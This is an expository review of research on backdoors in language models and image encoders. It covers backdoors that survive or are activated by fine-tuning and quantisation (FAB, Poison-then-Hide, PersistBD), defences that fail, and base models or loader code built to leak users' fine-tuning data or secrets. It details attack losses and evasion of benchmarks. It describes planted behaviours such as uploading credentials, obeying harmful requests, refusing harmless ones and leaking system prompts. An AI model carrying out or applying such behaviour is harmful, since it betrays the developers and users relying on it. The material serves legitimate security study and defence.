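Companies that build agents often fine-tune in two stages. They first train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for instance, was built from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of training on worked examples and extensive reinforcement learning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a simplified version of this process does to a backdoor.

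Zhan and colleagues used three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a particular comment in code, and the planted behaviour was a command that uploads a file of credentials to an outside address. At release, the backdoored models issued the command in all 100 triggered test cases. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on clean examples of an agent fixing software, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated the process with a version of the backdoor that they had refined to make it last. The table gives the attack success rate after each stage.

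| Model size | Plain backdoor, after worked examples | Plain backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor, after worked examples | Refined backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Clean examples removed most of the plain backdoor. That fits the gradient account, because in all three models the clean gradient initially pointed slightly against the backdoor. The rest is still a problem for an agent that may read the trigger many times. If encounters were independent, a 7% success rate would give a 77% chance of at least one upload in twenty.

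Reinforcement learning had almost no effect on the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. This agrees with *Sleeper Agents* and, according to Zhan and colleagues, with *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025), in which reinforcement learning improved an agent's ordinary work but left attack success essentially unchanged. But Zhan's reinforcement learning used a hundredth of the first stage's learning rate and a twentieth of its steps, so it had little chance to change the weights. The result therefore can't show that reinforcement learning generally leaves backdoors in place. When the trigger came as early as possible in the session, attack success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. With 100 test cases this could be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would recur.

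Zhan and colleagues made the refined version, PersistBD, by training an adapter on the backdoored model and merging it into the weights before release. They trained the adapter to preserve normal behaviour, lower *L<sub>b</sub>* further, and move the weights to a place where clean training would no longer oppose the backdoor. The attacker didn't have the developer's data, so they estimated the clean gradient from other software tasks. In every model the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor's gradient changed from negative to slightly positive.

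They also varied each property while holding the other roughly constant. Among backdoors whose gradients were about equally compatible with clean training, the weakest kept a 23% success rate after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Greater compatibility also generally helped backdoors survive, though not at every point. These results support the gradient account better than a comparison of two finished attacks would, because two attacks could differ in many other ways.

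The attack has a serious weakness in the largest model, however. Before any backdoor was planted, the model solved 101 of 300 problems on SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of fixing real software. The plain backdoor cut that to 20. A buyer who ran the benchmark and compared the result with the published score would know something was wrong. The two smaller models solved none of the problems even before the attack, so their scores could not fall. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning in a 30-billion-parameter model, but not that it can do so while staying hidden.

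Zhan and colleagues also adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-parameter agent, using an earlier division of the data. After clean fine-tuning, P-Trojan scored 52%, compared with 40% for the plain backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. The gain was much smaller than in P-Trojan's original tests. The task and model were different, and a rival team adapted the method, but the result is still a reason for downstream developers not to treat 99% persistence as typical.

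### When fine-tuning weakens a backdoor

Longer training helps, but with diminishing returns if the data stay the same. After the first 3,000 steps, the plain backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent still succeeded 20% of the time, and another 3,100 steps on the same examples lowered this only to 17%. Starting from about that point, Zhan and colleagues trained for 3,100 steps on new examples from different tasks, which lowered it to 2%. This is roughly what one would expect, because a model that has already fitted its examples gets only small gradients from seeing them again. The comparison is not clean, though, because the run that stayed with the old data lasted only 800 more steps, and the new examples were failed attempts at a task, whereas the old ones were successful. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish that the model was still as good at its job afterward.

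A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step. When Kurita and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 in the film-review test, the full attack's success rate fell from 100% to 65%, whereas adding weight decay left it at 100%, as the linear example would predict. With smaller batches as well as the higher rate, the full attack still flipped 50% to 63% of reviews, and ordinary poisoning flipped 10% to 40%. They suggest training at a rate just below the point where it becomes unstable. This reduces accuracy, by about two percentage points in their first test, and a developer who chose a base model for its general abilities may lose more than that. Training designed specifically to remove backdoors aims to do so with less loss of accuracy.

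Fine-tuning should weaken a backdoor most when the clean data happens to contain the trigger, because those examples train the model directly against the backdoor. Rare strings almost never appear in clean data by accident, but some other triggers do. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length as the trigger, so every long enough text contains it. The backdoored model disclosed its operator's confidential instructions once the input passed about 64 tokens, and did so every time by 67 tokens. After fine-tuning on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, it still did so about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the developer's own evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

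Some news articles are longer than the threshold, so the fine-tuning data may have contained the trigger along with ordinary answers. Wen and colleagues did not test whether this caused the decline, but they did mix contradictory examples into the data used to plant a simpler backdoor. A hundred such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only to 95% when it was any length above a threshold, where the poisoned examples covered a wider range of inputs.

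Studies conflict on whether a backdoor survives better when the developer's data overlap with the attacker's. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that a backdoor survived better when the victim fine-tuned on the attacker's dataset than on another dataset for the same task. Zhan's plain backdoor likewise kept a 40% success rate in the 7-billion-parameter model when the data split allowed some overlap, and 20% when it did not. But Cui and colleagues nearly eliminated the effect of their fixed trigger in two of three models by fine-tuning on clean examples of the task they had poisoned. A developer therefore can't predict much about a backdoor's survival from whether its data resemble what an attacker might have had.

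The choice between full fine-tuning and an adapter can matter more than any of this. In the 2024 study, full fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a sentence-triggered backdoor in LLaMA, an early open-weight model from Meta, to 14.19%. LoRA and three methods that train only a short learned prompt left it at 100%. The study attributes the gap to the number of weights trained, since training fewer weights causes less forgetting. That is probably most of the explanation, but an adapter can still change a model's response to a trigger if the training examples teach that change. Wen and colleagues planted their length trigger using LoRA alone, with 100% success. Clean examples don't teach the model to respond differently to a trigger, and a developer who picks LoRA to save money also gives up much of the accidental damage that full fine-tuning does to a backdoor.

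## Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

A persistent backdoor, such as the one Cui and colleagues planted with P-Trojan, already works in the released model, so a tester who happened to have the trigger could detect it. In other attacks, the released model behaves normally even when given the trigger. The planted behaviour appears only after a downstream developer fine-tunes the model, even though the fine-tuning data are clean.

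Some of these attacks use a conventional trigger, such as a mark on an image, which has no effect until someone fine-tunes the model. The developer's tests of the fine-tuned model can miss the behaviour, but the attacker must still get an input containing the trigger to the model. In other attacks, fine-tuning is itself the trigger, and the fine-tuned model misbehaves on ordinary inputs from any user. The attacker then doesn't need to do anything more but can't choose the victims, and the developer can find the problem by testing the model with the right kind of request.

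### Latent Backdoor

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of features, layer by layer, and its last layer assigns a label. In 2019 developers often adapted one by copying it, replacing the last layer with their own labels, and training only the last layer or two. They froze the other layers, leaving their weights unchanged. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li et al., 2019) introduced Latent Backdoor, an attack designed for this practice.

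Suppose an attacker publishes a model that recognises celebrities, expecting a company to adapt it to recognise staff. The attacker has photographs of one employee. They first retrain the model to recognise her, then design a small patch that gives any other face similar features to hers at some layer *K*. Next they adjust the weights to minimise

ℓ(*y*, *F*(*x*)) + *λD*(*F<sub>K</sub>*(*x* + patch), *φ*).

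The first term is the ordinary loss for giving image *x* its correct label *y*. In the second term, *F<sub>K</sub>* is the output of layer *K*, *φ* holds the employee's typical features at that layer, and *D* measures the difference between them. Finally, the attacker puts the celebrity labels back. The released model has no label for the employee, so no input can produce that label. The company completes the backdoor when it adds her label and trains the last layer. The model then identifies anyone wearing the patch as her.

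If the company freezes everything up to layer *K*, a patched face and the employee's own face still produce nearly the same features at that layer. The later layers can't separate the two faces, however the company trains those layers. The attacker can even use the model's instructions to recommend which layers to freeze.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on digits and 100% on the other three, using at most 50 images of the target. The adapted models were about as accurate on clean images as models built from a clean original, except in face recognition, where accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

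The attack fails when the developer trains every layer, because layer *K* then stops producing the features that the attacker arranged. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's success rate drops from 99% to 0%. Full fine-tuning of a language model trains every layer, and LoRA usually changes the output of layers throughout the network, so neither meets the condition that Latent Backdoor requires.

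### FAB and its three losses

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, dropped the assumption of frozen layers and made fine-tuning itself the trigger. Their attack, from ETH Zurich, is called FAB (fine-tuning-activated adversarial behaviours). It trains a language model to minimise

*λ<sub>r</sub>* KL(*θ*, *θ<sub>r</sub>*) + *λ<sub>m</sub>L<sub>a</sub>*(ft(*θ*)) + *λ<sub>n</sub>L<sub>a</sub>*(*θ* + *ε*).

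Here *θ* stands for the weights the attacker will release, and *L<sub>a</sub>* is a loss on examples of the planted behaviour, which is low when the model misbehaves as intended. The three *λ*s set how much each term counts.

The first term keeps the released model behaving normally by penalizing its KL divergence from a clean reference model, *θ<sub>r</sub>*. KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. The attacker computes this term on ordinary text mixed with some of the attack's own examples, so the model learns not to misbehave on those examples before it is fine-tuned.

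The second term simulates the victim's fine-tuning. At every training step, the attacker copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. The fine-tuned copy is written ft(*θ*). This term is low when the fine-tuned copy misbehaves, regardless of what the original does.

To lower that loss, the attacker needs to know how changing the released weights would change the fine-tuned ones. By the chain rule, the gradient is

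*J*<sup>T</sup>∇*L<sub>a</sub>*(ft(*θ*)),

where *J* records how much each fine-tuned weight moves when each starting weight moves. For a model with a billion weights, *J* would have 10<sup>18</sup> entries. After a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate *η*, it equals *I* − *ηH*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *H* contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. FAB uses a first-order approximation that sets *J* to *I*, as if nudging a starting weight moved the same fine-tuned weight by the same amount and no others. The attacker can then compute the gradient in the fine-tuned copy and apply it directly to the weights they plan to release.

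The third term trains the model to misbehave also when random noise *ε* is added to its weights. The noise represents the ways a real victim's training might differ from the simulation, and adding it takes little compute. In one test, removing this term cut the attack's success rate after fine-tuning on medical questions from 43.6% to 10.8%. Keeping the noise but removing the second term, which simulates fine-tuning, gave a success rate of only 0.2%, so the second term is essential.

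### FAB's results against clean models

Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours in language models: mentioning a fast-food brand in ordinary answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. They then fine-tuned the models for 2,000 steps on ordinary public datasets. The table shows how often Microsoft's Phi-2 advertised the brand and how often the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 complied with harmful requests, beside the rates for clean models after the same fine-tuning.

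| Behaviour and model | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, FAB | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Advertising, clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance, FAB | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Harmful compliance, clean | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

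The advertising can only have come from the attack, because the clean models never produced it. Harmful compliance is harder to attribute, since harmless fine-tuning also weakens safety training. Fine-tuning on mathematics raised harmful compliance to 94.7% in the FAB model and 24.2% in the clean model, so the attack accounts for about 70 percentage points. Because harmless fine-tuning can have this effect, a developer whose fine-tuned model had become unsafe might well blame their own training instead of an attacker.

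Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, produced almost no advertising. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the user's task and the planted behaviour, because Alpaca's answers contain no advertisements. In another of their experiments, which varied the dataset used to simulate the victim's fine-tuning, the attack always did worst when the victim used that same dataset. The main experiments all simulated fine-tuning on Alpaca, so this could also explain the result. The conflict probably still matters, because compliance with harmful requests reached 55.5% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and ordinary instruction data would seldom contradict that behaviour.

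Excessive refusal conflicts with most instruction data, and it was the hardest behaviour to activate. After fine-tuning on mathematics, refusals of harmless requests reached 25.2% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 3.1% in a clean model. After fine-tuning on code, they stayed below 1%. Careful tuning of the attack can make it much stronger. In Phi-2, the refusal rate after fine-tuning on mathematics was 21.7% in the main test, but it averaged 83.4% in later runs with a different weight on the first term. Refusals before fine-tuning averaged 5.0% in those runs. When that weight was too low, the model refused 95.8% of requests before any fine-tuning.

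Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements don't fully support their claim that FAB works in most realistic fine-tuning configurations. With default settings, the 1-billion-parameter model advertised in 43.6% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions, 26.1% after mathematics and 12.7% after code. Doubling the learning rate reduced all three figures to below 3%, and dividing it by five reduced them to below 5%. Of the settings they tried, only the defaults kept the rate above 10% on all three datasets. The backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who needs only some of a model's many users to activate it, but any particular developer may well not activate it.

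LoRA produced rates of only 8.8%, 3.6% and 0.2% on the same three datasets. These figures may understate its effect, because the LoRA run apparently used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, and people often use a higher one for LoRA. Persistent backdoors, by contrast, tend to survive LoRA better than full fine-tuning, so a developer can't treat either method as the safe one.

Planting the behaviour also lowered the models' benchmark scores. In Phi-2, the advertising attack lowered the score on a test of school science questions from 76.3 to 66.5 and the score on a broad knowledge test from 39.9 to 35.4. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the compliance attack lowered a programming score from 56.7 to 42.7 and a mathematics score from 68.5 to 56.4. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the FAB models as close to the originals on these benchmarks, but anyone who compared an altered copy with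 the original's published scores would notice a 14-point loss. If a developer planted the behaviour before a model's first release, users would have no original scores to compare it with.

An attacker could also hide the damage behind a genuine improvement. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a model on Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and then applied FAB. The model's accuracy on a Galician benchmark was 48%, versus 42% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising. People attracted by such a model would probably fine-tune it on more Galician text, but the experiment measured advertising only after fine-tuning on code, mathematics and medical questions.

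Gloaguen and colleagues also gave FAB a conventional trigger. They designed the 1-billion-parameter model to produce advertisements only after fine-tuning, and only when the prompt contained a chosen keyword. Before fine-tuning, the keyword had no effect. Afterwards, the model produced advertisements for 40.1% to 68.1% of prompts with the keyword, depending on the dataset, and for at most 0.4% of prompts without it. This variant is more worrying than the main attack because a developer testing the fine-tuned model would also need to know the keyword to detect the backdoor.

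### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues' attack, Poison-then-Hide, targets image encoders, which turn pictures into features for a classifier. It uses a conventional trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole picture that changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. The attacker has to collect a small dataset for the victim's likely task, and then works in three stages.

In the first stage, the attacker designs the pattern. They fine-tune ten copies of the encoder on the collected data and search for a pattern that makes the copies, but not the original encoder, predict the target label. Using several copies makes the pattern less dependent on the details of one training run.

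The second stage trains the encoder on the expected task with the pattern added to 5% of the images, so it learns the task and the backdoor together. Extra terms in the loss keep the encoder's weights and its answers on the original task close to what they were.

The third stage hides the backdoor. The attacker trains the encoder on triggered images with the penalty

max(0, *m* + *z<sub>t</sub>* − max<sub>*k*≠*t*</sub> *z<sub>k</sub>*),

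where *z<sub>t</sub>* is the score for the target label and *z<sub>k</sub>* the score for any other. The margin *m* is 2, so the penalty disappears once some other label beats the target by at least 2. The attacker then releases the encoder, and the victim's clean fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

Jin and colleagues do not claim to know exactly why the backdoor comes back. They found that encoders which learned the clean task better during the second stage generally had stronger backdoors after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). One plausible explanation is that the backdoor comes to rely on the same features as the task. The third stage would then suppress the backdoor's answer without removing those features, and the victim would strengthen them again by fine-tuning on the task.

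The clearest result is for ResNet-50, a common image network, which the victim fine-tuned to sort satellite images into 45 kinds of scene. The trigger produced the label "parking lot" 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, when accuracy on clean images was 93%. The 0.01% is weaker evidence that the backdoor was hidden than it looks, because the released encoder also classified clean satellite images at about chance. The best earlier attack in the comparison, a version of FAB adapted to images, succeeded 22% of the time after fine-tuning. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was harder to attack, with a success rate of 60% after fine-tuning.

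The headline figure of 97% is less informative. It comes from tissue slides with only two possible labels, tumour or no tumour, and the trigger already produced the target label 58% of the time before fine-tuning. FAB and another earlier attack also reached 97% on these slides. The success rate counts every triggered image that receives the target label, even if that label already applied, so Jin and colleagues also report a flip rate, which counts only images that the trigger changes from another label to the target. On slides from a hospital that the victim had not trained on, ResNet-50's success rate was 92% and its flip rate was 72%. FAB's flip rate was 58%, and the two flip rates had overlapping margins of error.

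The attacker does not need the victim's data. When the victim fine-tuned on a different collection of satellite images from the attacker's, the flip rate was 87% for ResNet-50 and 49% for CLIP. But the attacker must guess the task, and the victim's images must look reasonably similar to the attacker's. An attack prepared with photographs of house numbers had a flip rate of 45% when the victim fine-tuned on house numbers, but 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though the ten labels were the same and the model classified the handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. FAB has neither requirement, since it worked best when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on general instructions.

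The attack can also fail by chance. When the victim's data included clean, correctly labelled copies of all 919 images that the attacker had poisoned, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 0%. LoRA did not prevent the backdoor from activating, and the attack succeeded 55% of the time in a single run on a small network.

### Seven defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tried seven published defences. They ran most of the tests on ResNet-50 with satellite images, where the backdoor reached 87% without any defence.

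| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each label and looks for an unusually small one | Flagged none of 5 released models and 1 of 5 fine-tuned ones, with the wrong label |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger from the encoder alone | Flagged none of the 10 models |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes parts of the network that clean images seldom activate | 60% success if applied before the victim's fine-tuning; 20% if applied afterwards, rising to 48% after more training |
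| MIMIC | Trains the encoder to match a reference encoder | Below 4% success at first, then 7% to 47% after more fine-tuning |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious inputs | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model to ignore it | 82% success after further fine-tuning |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger and repairs the model, for CLIP only | Flagged 5 of 5 models and cut success to 2% |

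Several of these defences appeared to work until the model was retrained. For example, pruning the fine-tuned model reduced the backdoor to 20% but cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Retraining to recover the lost accuracy, as a developer naturally would, restored much of the backdoor.

MIMIC held up better when the reference was a clean encoder and the defender treated the already fine-tuned model. Attack success then rose only to 7% after more training. The 47% result came from using a pruned copy of the backdoored encoder as the reference. Few downstream developers have a clean encoder that they trust, and one who did could use it in place of the suspect one.

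CLIP-Inspector was the only defence that both found and repaired the backdoor. The 2% that remained is about what choosing among 45 labels at random would produce, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 95%. The test covered five backdoored models and no clean ones, so it did not measure how often CLIP-Inspector raises a false alarm.

### Attacks activated by quantisation

Quantisation, like fine-tuning, is a routine change that can activate a backdoor. It rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. If the allowed values are tenths, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so two models with different weights can become identical when quantised. An attacker can train a malicious model, work out the interval within which each weight rounds to the same value, then retrain the model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its interval. The released model behaves normally until someone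 quantises it, which restores the malicious behaviour.

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, introduced attacks that use such intervals against language models. Their method can be more precise than FAB because the rounding rule is public, while an attacker using FAB never sees the victim's fine-tuning data. But an attack built for one rounding rule may not work with another.

Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, replaced the exact calculation with an approximation that covers several kinds of change at once. They trained models to behave well as released and badly after a disturbance, using a different disturbance for each change they wanted to exploit. They added random noise to simulate quantisation, and deleted the smallest weights or whole blocks of the network to simulate pruning. To simulate merging with another model, they shrank the attacker's own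 changes and added noise. Like FAB, the method computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and applies it to the released ones.

The team tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters with 13 different transformations and three planted behaviours. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the planted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time after the transformation. Because 20% is a low threshold, the count shows how widely the attack applies more than how strong it is. The attack also worked with some transformations it was not designed for, including several compression methods that replace a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones.

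Quantisation also activated FAB. Storing the 1-billion-parameter advertising model with 4 bits per weight raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, although 8 bits per weight had no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. Both rates are higher than any the model reached after fine-tuning. FAB's normal behaviour seems to depend on fairly exact weights, and many kinds of disturbance can break it. Fine-tuning may have a weaker effect because it also teaches the model ordinary answers while disturbing the weights.

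This makes FAB harder to hide than its results before fine-tuning suggest. Intermediaries such as Unsloth routinely publish quantised copies of popular models, and users of a 4-bit copy would soon notice the advertisements. An attacker might prevent this by also training the quantised version to behave normally, but Gloaguen and colleagues did not test that. A developer can use quantisation or added noise as a quick check for FAB. Both attacks are a reason to test a model in the form it will run in.

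### Evidence for larger models

The evidence for these attacks is strongest in small language models and image encoders. FAB worked in language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with and without a keyword. Poison-then-Hide worked in several image encoders, including ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. Neither study tested a language model as large as the leading open-weight ones, some of which have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest model in the FAB study.

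Gloaguen and colleagues say they stopped at 3 billion parameters because of the compute required. That limits a university group more than a company that trains base models. The usual FAB run made 2,000 updates, each with 50 simulated steps on one example at a time, or 100,000 very small steps in total. Even in a large model, this would take little compute compared with pretraining. It is uncertain whether the method would still work at that size. Results from small models are a poor guide, since Li and colleagues' survey found that the success of fine-tuning attacks varies greatly between models and doesn't rise or fall steadily with size.

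The victim's training in these experiments was also simpler than what many companies do. Gloaguen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on worked examples. Preference training lowered the advertising rate in the 1-billion-parameter model to 12%, and training it to match another model's output probabilities gave 7% to 17%. They did not test long reinforcement learning or further pretraining of the kind Cursor applied to Kimi K2.5. The planted behaviours were simple too. Nobody in these studies built a model that began to steal data or write exploitable code only after fine-tuning, although the keyword variant suggests how someone might try. For a developer adapting a very large model, this kind of attack is credible, but researchers have not yet demonstrated it.

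## Base models built to leak their users' fine-tuning data

A fine-tuned model carries traces of its fine-tuning data in its weights, and the maker of the base model can prepare the weights before release so that those traces are easy to retrieve. Once a developer has fine-tuned the model on private data, the maker must be able to send it prompts, and can then collect the data from its answers. Fine-tuning on the developer's own machines does not prevent this, because the maker never needs access to them.

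### Training a model to repeat requests it has seen

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that recovers the user requests in a chat model's fine-tuning data. Before release, the base model's maker adds examples to its own training data that pair a secret instruction with a real request from that data. The instruction names an opening word, such as "What", and the request begins with that word. If no request begins with the word, the model learns to reply that it has seen none. The maker also mixes in ordinary examples to preserve the model's general ability.

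In a second version, the maker adds reinforcement learning. It rewards an output *r* with

2|*p*| / (|*x*| + |*r*|),

where *x* is the training request that agrees with *r* for longest from the first token, *p* is the part they share, and the bars count tokens. A perfect copy scores 1, and an output that goes wrong at the first token scores 0. Zhang and colleagues also use this score, the match ratio, to measure the attack. The two versions performed about equally well.

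The maker has never seen the developer's data, so the model has to learn a general behavior instead of particular answers. This behavior depends on a common training setting. Zhang and colleagues used a version of TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, that by default computed the loss on the whole example, so the model learned to predict users' requests as well as the answers. In a chat, the model normally writes only the answers. The secret instruction makes it answer with what it predicts a user would write. Fine-tuning changes that prediction, and therefore the output.

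Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation on requests beginning with "Please". They measured the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's response to the secret instruction and its prediction of a user's request. The divergence was 0.61 with a clean base model and 0.11 with a backdoored one.

As with other persistent backdoors, clean fine-tuning is unlikely to weaken this one, and it also supplies the private text that the backdoor leaks. In one run, the average match ratio rose from 10.5% after the first pass through the developer's data to 62.9% after the tenth.

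### How much the maker recovers

Zhang and colleagues planted the backdoor in four models using 5,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public instruction dataset. They then fine-tuned the models as a developer would, for five passes on 5,000 examples from either Dolly, a set of general instructions, or Finance, which adds questions about money. Almost none of these requests appeared in the maker's data. The table gives the match ratio for the best of ten outputs when the maker names a word that actually begins a request. The clean models received the same fine-tuning and the same instruction.

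| Base model | Dolly, clean | Dolly, backdoored | Finance, clean | Finance, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 23.5% | 49.4% | 19.4% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 27.4% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 29.8% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 33.0% | 81.3% | 38.2% | 76.5% |

The backdoor changed scores on a broad knowledge test by at most one point, so benchmarks would not have exposed it.

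In practice the maker would have to guess the opening words. Zhang and colleagues tried the 50 to 300 most common ones from public datasets, dropped those that the model seemed not to have seen, and collected 2,000 outputs for each of the rest. The study's headline figure comes from the best case, in which the outputs included exact copies of 76.3% of the developer's 5,000 requests. Recovering that many could take as many as 600,000 prompts. The outputs would also contain many false requests, which the figure doesn't measure, and the maker would have no certain way to tell them from real ones, although memorised requests tend to recur.

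Guessing the opening words was also easier than it should have been, because Dolly was one of the public datasets that supplied the word list. The 50 most common words covered 88.5% of Dolly's requests. A list of 30 words drawn only from other datasets covered 63.6% of Dolly and 44.3% of Finance. The overlap probably inflates the 76.3%, but a version of the attack that used no opening words still recovered 41.3% of the Dolly requests from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 15,000 prompts, compared with 5.0% for a clean model.

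Under ideal conditions, the base model's maker extracted 94.9% of the requests in the fine-tuning data from the 32-billion-parameter model. For this result, the maker knew every opening word and how many requests began with it, and collected 200 outputs per request, or a million in total.

Zhang and colleagues say that the attack also works when the developer's data are very unlike the maker's, citing a test on mathematics problems. Their published results for that test are identical to the Finance results, which looks like a copying error. But a separate mathematics experiment, which they ran to test a defence, gave a match ratio of 83.0% for Llama 3.1, so the claim is probably right.

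The attack recovers the requests in the fine-tuning data but not the answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that the requests are more valuable, because anyone who has them can get good answers from a strong model. That is true of a carefully collected set of mathematics problems, but less so for a company whose secrets are in the answers. For personal data, the requests may well be the sensitive part, since customers describe their affairs in them.

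The maker also has to find the models that were fine-tuned from its own. Many developers name the base model they used. To identify the others, Zhang and colleagues trained base models to answer a meaningless question with a specific meaningless reply. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still gave that reply 99% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 81% of the time.

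### Earlier privacy backdoors

Two years earlier, Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, had stored training examples directly in the weights. Their "data trap" is a single unit in the network that outputs

*h* = max(0, *w* · *x* + *b*),

with *w* and *b* set so that very few inputs *x* make it positive. When one does, a training step with learning rate *η* changes the unit's weights by

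Δ*w* = −*η* (∂*L*/∂*h*) *x* and Δ*b* = −*η* (∂*L*/∂*h*).

The maker knows the original values of *w* and *b*, so it can subtract them from the fine-tuned values to get Δ*w* and Δ*b*. Dividing Δ*w* by Δ*b* then gives *x*, the private input. To keep thousands of later training steps from overwriting the captured example, Feng and Tramèr made the first activation lower the unit's output so far that no later input can activate it.

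Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of examples from an image model and from BERT, including nearly perfect copies of questions from a small public dataset. This result is stronger than Zhang's in one way, because the maker reads the examples from the weights and doesn't have to sift through guesses. But the conditions are much harder to meet, because the maker needs the fine-tuned weights and the developer must have trained every weight on a classification task. They did not test LoRA. The backdoor also reduced accuracy, and traps that failed to close could ruin the fine-tuning. With query access alone, they extracted data only from a small, simple network.

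In *PreCurious*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) took a less direct approach and made the base model more prone to memorise. In the basic version, the maker first trains the model on data similar to the victim's. The model learns what the two datasets have in common, so during fine-tuning it soon starts memorising individual examples. The main test was membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data. When the victim trained an adapter on GPT-2, the attack identified 68.3% of the medical abstracts in the training data at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.5% for a clean base model. On company emails, the rate rose only from 0.3% to 2.4%.

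Liu and colleagues assumed that the maker has similar data and can learn the fine-tuned model's loss on a chosen text. Zhang and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for their setting because many chatbots return only text. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), whose paper is also called *Privacy Backdoors*, likewise poisoned base models to strengthen membership inference. They recommend that developers publish checksums to guard against altered copies.

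### Leaks through supplied code

All of these attacks work through the weights alone. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead describes an attack through the program code that comes with some models. The developer runs this code to load the model, and it stays active during fine-tuning. The code searches the training data for secrets such as passwords and access keys, numbers each one, and trains the model to reveal a secret when someone asks for its number. It hides the extra training by reporting only the ordinary loss. The model's maker later asks for each number in turn, and a check code in each reply shows whether the secret is genuine.

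Li and colleagues inserted artificial secrets into three datasets and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each. The attack recovered 98% to 100% of the secrets exactly and lowered performance on the main task by 1% to 3%. When they nearly doubled the share of secrets in the data, recovery fell to 67%. Four code scanners raised no alert, and two AI models asked to audit the code failed to recognise the attack.

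Zhang's method recovered none of the same secrets. Li and colleagues count a recovery only if the check code is also right, and only their own attack produces check codes, so Zhang's method could not have scored above zero unless they dropped that requirement for the comparison. It might have done poorly anyway, since a weights-only attack would plausibly struggle with random strings that appear once.

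The two kinds of attack require different precautions. A developer can block the code attack by refusing to run code from the model's repository and using a trusted implementation of the same architecture. That isn't always easy. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face required their own code. Disconnecting the training machine from the internet does not prevent either kind of attack, because the data leaks later, through the deployed model.

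### Which deployments are exposed

A public chatbot fine-tuned on private data meets every condition, because the base model's maker can open an account like anyone else. A paid API carries nearly the same risk. An internal tool is much safer, since the maker would need an employee's help or a stolen login. That protection weakens if outsiders can reach the model indirectly, such as when it automatically answers customers' emails. A model that can call tools might also send data out by itself.

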